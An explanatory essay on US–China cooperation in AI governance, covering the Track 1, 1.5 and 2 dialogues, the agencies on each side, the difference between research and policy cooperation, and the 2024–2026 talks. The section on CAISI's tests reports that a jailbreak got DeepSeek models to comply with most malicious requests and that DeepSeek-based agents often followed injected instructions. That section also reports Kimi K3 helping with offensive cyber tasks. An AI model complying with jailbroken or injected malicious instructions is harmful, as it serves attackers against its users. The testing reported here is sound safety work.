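# Research cooperation and policy cooperation on AI governance between the United States and China

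## The governments, institutes and meetings involved

The United States and China cooperate on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) through policy and research. Policy cooperation takes place between the two governments, which sometimes exchange information, make commitments to each other or align their rules. In research cooperation, scientists and policy scholars from both countries write joint statements, glossaries and risk assessments that bind no government. The US government turned to deregulating AI in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The two governments held formal talks on AI risk in May 2024 and did not resume them until after Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to do so in May 2026.

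AI governance means the rules, standards, tests and institutions people use to manage the risks of AI. It includes a Chinese regulation on synthetic content and a laboratory test of whether a chatbot would help someone make a chemical weapon. It also includes a promise between heads of state that humans will always take part in military decisions that use AI, such as the one reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

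American and Chinese companies build most of the frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, spoke of "two leading AI powers" in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, summarises more specific reasons for the two countries to talk, given by Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. AI can give people who work for no state the means to carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, which threatens both countries. An AI system that malfunctions could also look like a deliberate attack, which is most dangerous between two armed rivals.

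The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, goes further in an essay described in the same newsletter, arguing that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries to an effective framework. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai warns in the same newsletter against a closed club of technological powers, and Guo restated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel. Private firms also developed most of the technology, so neither state has a monopoly on it like the one governments have on nuclear weapons. Still, rules that left out either country would miss a large part of frontier AI, whether or not the two could impose rules on everyone else.

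### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify meetings by who attends. In Track 1 meetings, officials speak for their governments. In Track 1.5 meetings, officials attend in a private capacity and talk with outside experts. Track 2 meetings include no serving officials.

The two governments discussed AI at a Track 1 meeting in New York on 20 September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American one. The meeting was mainly about trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI part in a single sentence. China's commerce ministry later described it, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Because the talks used this mechanism, trade negotiators handled AI. At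 the 2024 talks in Geneva, the American delegation had come from the National Security Council and the State Department, and the Chinese one from the foreign ministry.

Days later the two governments established a permanent dialogue, which each calls by a different name. The White House announced it as the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements. Trump dislikes the word "AI", and since 2026 his administration's official term for the technology has been "super intelligence". Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but an American document on "SI" may be about existing technology such as chatbots.

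A China-US Track 1.5 dialogue series has run since 2023. Its third round was held in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with AI, political trust and trade on the agenda. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks sent representatives. The only American participant it names is the Asia Society, a New York non-profit. The Chinese government clearly took part, but it is harder to establish whether the US government did. Meetings labelled Track 1.5 can have much more official participation from one side than from the other.

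The best-known Track 2 dialogue on AI is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University. It covers AI in national security and had been running for seven years by the summer of 2026. Two of its American members, the former US officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference. Hass has met sceptics, both in government and since leaving it, who doubt that people without office can move anything forward. Edelman argues that officials depend on outsiders because they have no time themselves for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies. He adds that the participants can try out ideas because they represent nobody, which gives their governments "total deniability" and leaves them free to take up some of the results or none.

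Edelman and Hass make modest claims for their own work. Edelman concedes that a Track 2 group never has more access than a Track 1 delegation and can only hope to bring better ideas. Hass recalls meetings that seemed to make no progress, with sudden advances in between. Edelman says the two sides kept coming because each had an interest in avoiding an unintended conflict, not because they trusted each other.

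"Unofficial" describes the capacity in which a person speaks, and Track 2 participants can still be close to government. Many have held office, as these two have, and some of the Chinese scholars advise the state.

### The American agencies

No single American agency is in charge of AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after the May 2026 agreement, centers on an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who know how to test a frontier model have little power and most officials with power cannot test one. It finds the same gap in Beijing. Three American bodies appear repeatedly in the history of cooperation with China.

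The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House science office. Its director, Michael Kratsios, contributed to the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, and the office has focused more on promoting AI than on restraining it.

The Treasury is involved because Bessent led the trade negotiations from which the AI dialogue grew. AI is not a traditional Treasury subject, and Asia Society expects his small staff to be stretched. The agenda is technical. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists an exchange of testing methods and a direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents. The Treasury will need people from another department for the exchange of testing methods.

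Most of those people work in a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration created the centre as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let the centre evaluate advanced models. These agreements are voluntary, and the centre does not issue licences and cannot stop a release.

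The centre's official tasks make it an awkward partner for China. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tests for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, which a Chinese evaluator might well want to discuss. The same list includes assessing the systems of "adversaries" for backdoors and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) had already listed tracking the competition with China among the centre's focus areas. The experts an American delegation would most need for a technical exchange therefore also examine Chinese models on behalf of a government that competes with China.

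The centre is also weak for its task. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a similar report by the news site The Information that the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director to co-manage the centre, and that three of its senior officials were to move to the White House and report to them. The centre has stopped releasing its reports on how particular models perform,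 but the Associated Press overstated this when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system's help.

### The Chinese bodies

China's foreign ministry speaks for the country on AI at the United Nations and on the dialogue with Washington, but it has little authority over AI policy at home. Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that run Chinese AI policy. These include the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content and requires security assessments from developers of large language models. The ministry relies on think tanks for intellectual support, above all Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, so American scholars who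 talk to the institute's leaders are talking to the ministry's advisers. Its founding dean, Xue Lan, also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and its honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its staff work on testing, standards and security assessment.

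TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework with the country's computer emergency response centre in September 2024, and a second version a year later. The second version grades risks and covers the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as the loss of human control over AI. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks, and a natural starting point for technical talks with the United States.

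The China AI Development and Safety Research Network (CnAISDA), also called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English sources, appeared in February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris. Its convenors include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. CnAISDA is only partly equivalent to CAISI, though foreigners sometimes treat it as China's counterpart. CAISI is a government agency with its own testers, while CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. The network itself tests no models, though several members do. If the two governments want their technical experts to meet, the United States can therefore send an agency, but China must first decide which member of the network will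 represent it.

One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US Entity List since 2025. The list names foreign organisations subject to American export restrictions, and Asia Society expects the listing to make the academy's participation awkward.

### The unofficial institutes

Brookings is the American side of the Track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is the Chinese side. Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS, and her colleague Sun Chenghao writes on AI in nuclear command. CISS has also published a comparative report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

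The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At these meetings, senior scientists from China and Western countries agree on statements and sign them in their own names. The signatories include Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua.

Concordia AI, whose newsletter carried Xiao's views, reports on Chinese AI safety work for foreign readers and also takes part in it. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks. Asia Society calls Concordia AI the most active Track 2 connector between the two countries' safety communities.

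The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, studies Chinese AI policy. In June 2025, one of its researchers, Scott Singer, published an account of how CnAISDA came about.

These institutes have had contacts that the American government largely lacked. Asia Society judged that, by the middle of 2026, US officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. Asia Society has a stake in unofficial diplomacy, but the record of the two main channels supports its judgement. The Geneva channel of 2024 ended with the change of administration in Washington, while the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which had begun years earlier, continued. A single dialogue between well-connected institutions is not enough to establish whether joint research on governing AI generally continues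 when a government drops an AI policy, or whether governments gained anything from the dialogue.

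## How research cooperation differs from policy cooperation

Yaqi Li, an international relations graduate who has held research posts in Singapore and Shanghai, distinguishes the two kinds of cooperation in a 2026 China Focus essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. For Li, governments cooperate on policy when they coordinate regulation, standards or enforcement, while research cooperation is "the joint production of technical knowledge, shared vocabulary, and risk assessments" by institutions in different countries. Li uses the distinction to explain how cooperation could seem to collapse and grow at once in 2025, when Washington was pulling out of international AI governance while American and Chinese researchers kept meeting.

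Li's essay, written before the two presidents agreed to AI talks in May 2026, lists regulation, standards and enforcement as what governments do together. It leaves out other agreements that only governments could have made. During Xi's state visit that September, the governments set up their dialogue and, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, had agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

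Policy cooperation includes any information that governments exchange or commitments they make in their official capacity, as well as the rules they align. In research cooperation, people or institutions from both countries produce work together, and that work binds no government. For example, Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS wrote a glossary of AI terms in national security that gives American and Chinese definitions side by side. An American official can use a term in another sense without breaking any commitment to China. Li points out that the glossary does not harmonise policy, but it helps people in two regulatory systems to be sure they are talking about the same thing.

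### Coordination and collaboration

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. In collaboration, they pursue shared goals jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed their intention to guide AI towards good uses, without undertaking any joint work. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. They concede that scholars have not agreed on what these terms mean.

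Governments and researchers can each both coordinate and collaborate, although governments often coordinate through statements and scholars often collaborate on papers. Governments carried out both of the examples above, the statement and the joint test. Among researchers, scientists from China and Western countries coordinated at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where they agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human approval, and then went back to their separate laboratories. Brookings and Tsinghua collaborated on their glossary, which neither could have produced alone.

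The official agreements show the same split between coordination and collaboration. The 2024 nuclear agreement is coordination, because each government keeps its own people in charge of its own weapons. The incident channel, if it works, will be collaboration, because someone in the other government has to answer.

A government can quietly abandon a coordinated policy position by changing what it does at home, and outsiders may take years to notice. But when one side leaves a research collaboration, the work stops and the other side knows at once. Research collaboration also requires people to share data, equipment or access, and most of the security worries about joint research arise from this sharing.

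### Four questions for telling them apart

Many activities do not fall neatly under either definition. Four questions help to place them.

| Question | Policy cooperation | Research cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part, and in what capacity? | Officials speaking for their governments | Researchers, former officials and institutes speaking for themselves |
| What do they produce? | Commitments, official channels, aligned rules, exchanges of official information | Papers, glossaries, risk assessments, statements that individuals sign |
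| Who can end it? | Either government | The participants and their funders, though a government can obstruct them |
| What follows if a party ignores the result? | A government has gone back on its word, and the other can protest or retaliate | Nobody has broken a promise, and the work simply has less effect |

American and Chinese commitments on AI are promises with little legal force. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) observed as the September summit closed that the presidents had reached no formal AI agreement. The two governments then issued separate announcements, which differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council as promising it "in November 2026". No court could enforce either text. But if Beijing sent a warning through the new channel and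 no American replied, China could complain at the next meeting, whereas a scientist who signed the red lines in Beijing has no such claim on the American government.

Funding largely determines who can end a project. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so neither government can stop it by cutting a budget. Li generalises from this that research cooperation needs no diplomatic agreement, government budget or political sponsorship. This is truer of the American participants than of the Chinese ones, many of whom work for state institutions.

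### Meetings, standards, joint tests and laboratories

Officials at a Track 1.5 meeting cannot commit their governments to anything, so the meeting is not policy cooperation. It may not be research cooperation either, because the participants may not produce anything together. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes an academic workshop of this sort at Peking University in May 2025, where American and Chinese scholars showed great interest in new ways of regulating AI, but it mentions no joint text. "Unofficial contact" is a better name for such meetings. Because officials take part in a Track 1.5 series, a ministry can end it by telling its staff not to attend.

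Standards committees are harder to classify as research or policy cooperation. Li counts standards as policy. Bucknall and colleagues treat protocols, whether voluntary or binding, as codifications of existing knowledge, and warn that politics can intrude on them more easily than on academic research. Law made elsewhere can also give a standard force. Bucknall and colleagues note that, to prevent favouritism, a World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. In their account, this has given Chinese actors a justification for enforcing on foreign companies in China certain standards that Chinese actors had themselves largely pushed through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. They regard such misuse as the exception.

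A technical document that binds nobody while engineers are drafting it may bind companies a few years later, even if its text has not changed, so the stages are best classified separately. Engineers who compare test methods and draft text on their own behalf are doing research. Governments are cooperating on policy once they adopt the text or send delegates to negotiate it. Werbach makes a similar division for methods of assessing AI systems, where the two countries could do technical work together or approve standards so that each accepts the other's assessments.

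The four questions can have conflicting answers when two state institutes run a joint test. For example, in July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model did much worse than the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with them. The testers worked for their governments, and either government could have called off the test. But the test produced a set of measurements that no government had promised to act on.

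This is policy cooperation under the definitions above because governments officially exchanged the information, even though it was scientific. The exchange of testing methods that commentators expect from the new US–China dialogue would also be policy cooperation. It would look like science and might involve the same people who attend academic workshops, but it would depend on the two presidents in a way that a workshop does not.

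A joint laboratory funded by both states would involve both kinds of cooperation. The usual models are the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion project. The governments' agreement to pay for the laboratory is policy cooperation, and the scientists' work inside it is research cooperation. A state would break a commitment if it stopped paying, but not if it ignored the laboratory's findings. Projects with official backing can still be slow; Bucknall and colleagues describe ITER as nine years behind schedule. They also cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of verification for nuclear weapons, which helped advance arms control. Both governments wanted that research because they intended to make commitments that each could verify.

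### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

American officials do a good deal of research on Chinese AI without Chinese partners. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The first appeared that September in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

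Some of the results would interest anyone who works on AI safety. When the testers used a common "jailbreaking" technique to get round the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the study as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

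CAISI did not need DeepSeek's help to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the company publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested the model on cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own report had rated V4 roughly level with American models that were two months old.

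CAISI reached its figure with a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. The method assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as capability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and put them on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than twelve times V4's.

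The two estimates differ mostly because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests. On familiar science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and the gap was almost as wide on a set of abstract puzzles that is only partly open to outsiders. CAISI sensibly committed to its tests before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Keeping tests secret also prevents developers from training a model on them. But CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, even though V4's published scores in two of its weak areas, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, rest on one benchmark each. DeepSeek's engineers also cannot rerun PortBench to check the result. A jointly designed test could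 settle a dispute like this, which neither side can settle alone.

CAISI has continued the series. It judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, from another Chinese company, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release in June. NIST also lists an entry on its successor, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. So the centre seems to have kept publishing about Chinese models after Congress began to ask, that same month, why it had stopped releasing some of its safety reports.

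This research is not cooperation, because both definitions require participants from both countries and the Chinese companies took no part. Chinese developers can read the reports and fix the weaknesses, and they can also read NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and the draft guidance it announces. But if publication alone counted as cooperation, almost all open science would qualify.

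CAISI's warnings about DeepSeek differ from an earlier one-sided act that Bucknall and colleagues count as cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The Americans intended the Soviets to use the designs, and both governments recognised that they would benefit. CAISI addressed its warnings to American developers, consumers and officials. The case would be much closer to that of the nuclear devices if CAISI sent its findings to DeepSeek before publication so that the company could fix the faults.

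### Institutes that belong to the state

It is hardest to establish that researchers are speaking in a personal capacity when a government employs them. Li notes that CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both members of the CnAISDA network, have direct government ties. Western researchers therefore have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent analysis or the state's position. Some of CAICT's work is also close to regulation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it has issued voluntary safety commitments that several leading Chinese AI developers signed.

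The problem also arises in the United States. The American testing centre reports informally to the White House, and some critics of this arrangement worry that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, according to the Associated Press article on ABC News. Others thought the arrangement could bring the centre prominence and money. Chinese scientists now have much the same reason to be cautious about the centre's reports as Americans have with CAICT's.

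Whether cooperation counts as research or policy depends on the particular piece of work, not on ownership of the institutions alone. If state ownership ruled out research cooperation, it would exclude the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary and almost all work with Chinese public universities. A CAICT engineer who writes a paper with an American academic is cooperating on research, provided that the paper commits no government. If the same engineer joins a delegation to the official dialogue, that is policy cooperation. Official sponsorship does not necessarily turn a research text into policy cooperation either. Singapore's government hosted the conference that produced the *Singapore Consensus* on priorities for AI safety research in 2025, but the 88 people who signed it did not commit their governments.

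State ownership matters more in determining who can end the work. A ministry can stop its own institute from taking part with a single instruction that nobody outside need ever see. A grant from a foundation in California cannot make up for that. Research cooperation with state institutes is therefore exposed to political decisions on the state's side, even when all the money on the other side is private.

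### Research on AI governance and AI research in general

Most joint American and Chinese work on AI is not about governance. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that the American company had set up in China in 1998, introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. This was a major advance in AI, but it did not address the technology's risks. Technical safety research is narrower and includes, for example, making models resist malicious instructions. Governance research studies the rules, standards, tests and institutions for managing AI. It may involve no engineering, as when people from the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI.

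The two main sources define the scope of research cooperation differently. Li includes glossaries and comparisons of regulation, while Bucknall and colleagues cover only technical work on safety and on methods of governance, such as ways to verify how much computing power a developer has used. Their assessment of the risks of working with a rival therefore does not apply directly to a glossary, which involves no code or hardware. The categories overlap, because some safety techniques also make models more capable, and a joint definition of an "AI incident" would need both engineers and lawyers.

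People on both sides of the argument overlook these boundaries. An opponent may cite residual networks as a reason to stop American academics from discussing risk assessments with Chinese colleagues, although such discussions have never produced anything comparable. A supporter may cite the many joint papers as proof that cooperation on governance is going well. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers. But Americans write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors. The safety data also end in 2022, because the figures for the next two years were incomplete, so they cannot show what happened to research on AI governance after January 2025.

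## What broke in 2025 and what the governments resumed in 2026

People often say that American cooperation with China on AI policy broke down in 2025, but they can mean four different things. A government can deregulate AI at home, refuse multilateral rules and institutions, stop discussing AI risks with the other government, or take hostile measures against the other country's AI industry, such as export controls, blacklists and sanctions.

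Strictly speaking, a government withdraws from cooperation only when it rejects multilateral rules it used to support or stops talking to the other government. A country that has repealed all its AI rules can still warn a rival about a dangerous accident, and officials can compare safety tests with a country to which they refuse to sell chips. But deregulation leaves fewer rules to align, and hostile measures give each government a reason to doubt the other's motives. Between 2024 and 2026, support for multilateral rules, talks between the two governments, domestic regulation and hostile measures changed at different times and sometimes in opposite directions.

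### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The official dialogue on AI dates back to a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Delegations from the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus reported that the talks produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, and that nobody had expected any. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive". The Chinese government described them in similar terms on its website, gov.cn, and proposed the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

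In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames the meeting's lack of progress on the choice of delegates. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also think the meeting stalled and want each government to pair senior officials with technical experts in future.

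China's delegation included people from agencies that deal with AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, with support from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration. The article gives more weight to what each government wanted. It says Beijing treated AI talks much as it had treated climate talks, as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

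The Chinese delegates objected to American restrictions on chips, while the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. More engineers on the Chinese side would not have removed this difference. Singer mentions a possible "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Washington rejected that idea in 2024, and he thinks it should do so again.

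After the Geneva talks, the two governments agreed to hold a second round but never did so under Biden. The gap in official talks on AI risk therefore began before Trump returned to office. It lasted 28 months, the first eight of them under Biden, until official talks on AI resumed in New York in September 2026.

Biden and Xi discussed AI once more in that period, in Lima in November 2024, where they reached their agreement on nuclear weapons and affirmed "the need to maintain human control". According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. Concordia AI's newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement. The talks did come first, but the newsletter doesn't explain how they led to the agreement, and other officials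 or unofficial experts may have prepared the wording.

### The American withdrawal of 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed in October 2023, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Among other things, the order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review what the government had done under Biden's order and to drop anything that hindered American leadership in AI.

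This domestic deregulation broke no promise to China, but it left the two governments with less to compare. Chinese developers still had to submit security assessments to the Cyberspace Administration, while American developers no longer faced a comparable federal requirement.

The United States made public its refusal of multilateral rules at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. About sixty signatories, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. The British government objected instead that the statement was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security.

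The British case shows that a government could decline to sign in Paris without opposing shared rules in general. The American refusal was a break mainly because the United States, like China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in November 2023, and because the two countries had co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations General Assembly in 2024.

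When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renaming did not end any cooperation with China, because China had never belonged to the international network of safety institutes that the Biden administration convened in November 2024.

The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. It directed federal agencies to remove rules that slowed AI development. It also called for stronger export controls and for American efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. But it kept some of the safety work that Biden's officials had begun, including tests of frontier models for national security risks and research on how models reach their answers. Three days later, in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

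Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration was still willing to lead an international project that used the technology. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead work on an AI system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

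The two governments still had no dialogue on AI safety in 2025. According to Geopolitechs, many people expected Trump's return to restart it, but his government was lukewarm. American and Chinese negotiators did talk about AI that year, but mostly about which chips and how much computing power China could buy.

### Chip controls and the truce of October 2025

The Biden administration had already imposed the first broad controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but it let sales resume in July. At the end of September it extended the Entity List's export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. Beijing responded with broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and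 electronics.

Trump and Xi then agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that the United States, among other concessions, delayed enforcing the rule on affiliates until 10 November 2026. China suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026, as the sociologist Junmin Wang notes in DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

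The United States also approved sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, but this time Beijing held up the deal. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's forum that Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power but security officials feared deeper dependence on American technology.

Hostile measures began to ease while Washington still rejected global rules, more than six months before the two presidents agreed to talks on AI risk.

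### The Beijing summit and the June 2026 orders

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement on AI talks. The White House had not formally announced it by then, but Trump and Bessent had discussed it in television interviews, which Geopolitechs reproduces. Trump told Fox News that agreeing on guardrails with a competitor was "a little hard", and then that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models.

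One reason for the new interest was Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to a limited group of users. According to Singer, frontier models such as Mythos had already found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Lee writes that the Chinese at first suspected American hype or an excuse to deny them access. They later worried that American firms would keep such tools to themselves and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. That worry gave Beijing its own reason to want an understanding about cyberattacks.

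The presidents had reasons to meet other than Mythos. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, argues in DigiChina's forum that the summit's central purpose was to reaffirm the Busan pledge against major escalations such as new export controls. He adds that the presidents apparently did not reaffirm it. At a summit on trade and stability, they agreed to talk about AI but left the dispute over chips unresolved.

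Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the governments planned to meet in September. They met in New York on 20 September, 18 weeks after the summit.

American domestic policy also changed in June 2026, when the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) summarises the two documents, which treat AI safety as a matter of national security. They cover cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military applications and malicious use, and promote the evaluation of frontier models and closer work between government and companies.

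The two documents partly returned the government to its position before January 2025 by again making the dangers of frontier models a federal priority. But Xiao's summary mentions no binding duty like the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110, and Bessent had stressed in May that everything the companies were doing was voluntary. The emphasis on national security gave American officials a reason to discuss cyberattacks and terrorism with Beijing, but Xiao observes that Washington increasingly treated China's own frontier AI as a strategic threat.

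Xiao also criticises her own side because Beijing kept asking for substantive technical talks without publicly setting out an agenda, so most of the proposals under discussion were American.

### The September agreement in two versions

Before Xi's state visit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on this alert channel at the New York talks. Both governments then announced the channel together with the dialogue. The American announcement is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese announcement is the seventh of eight points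 in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

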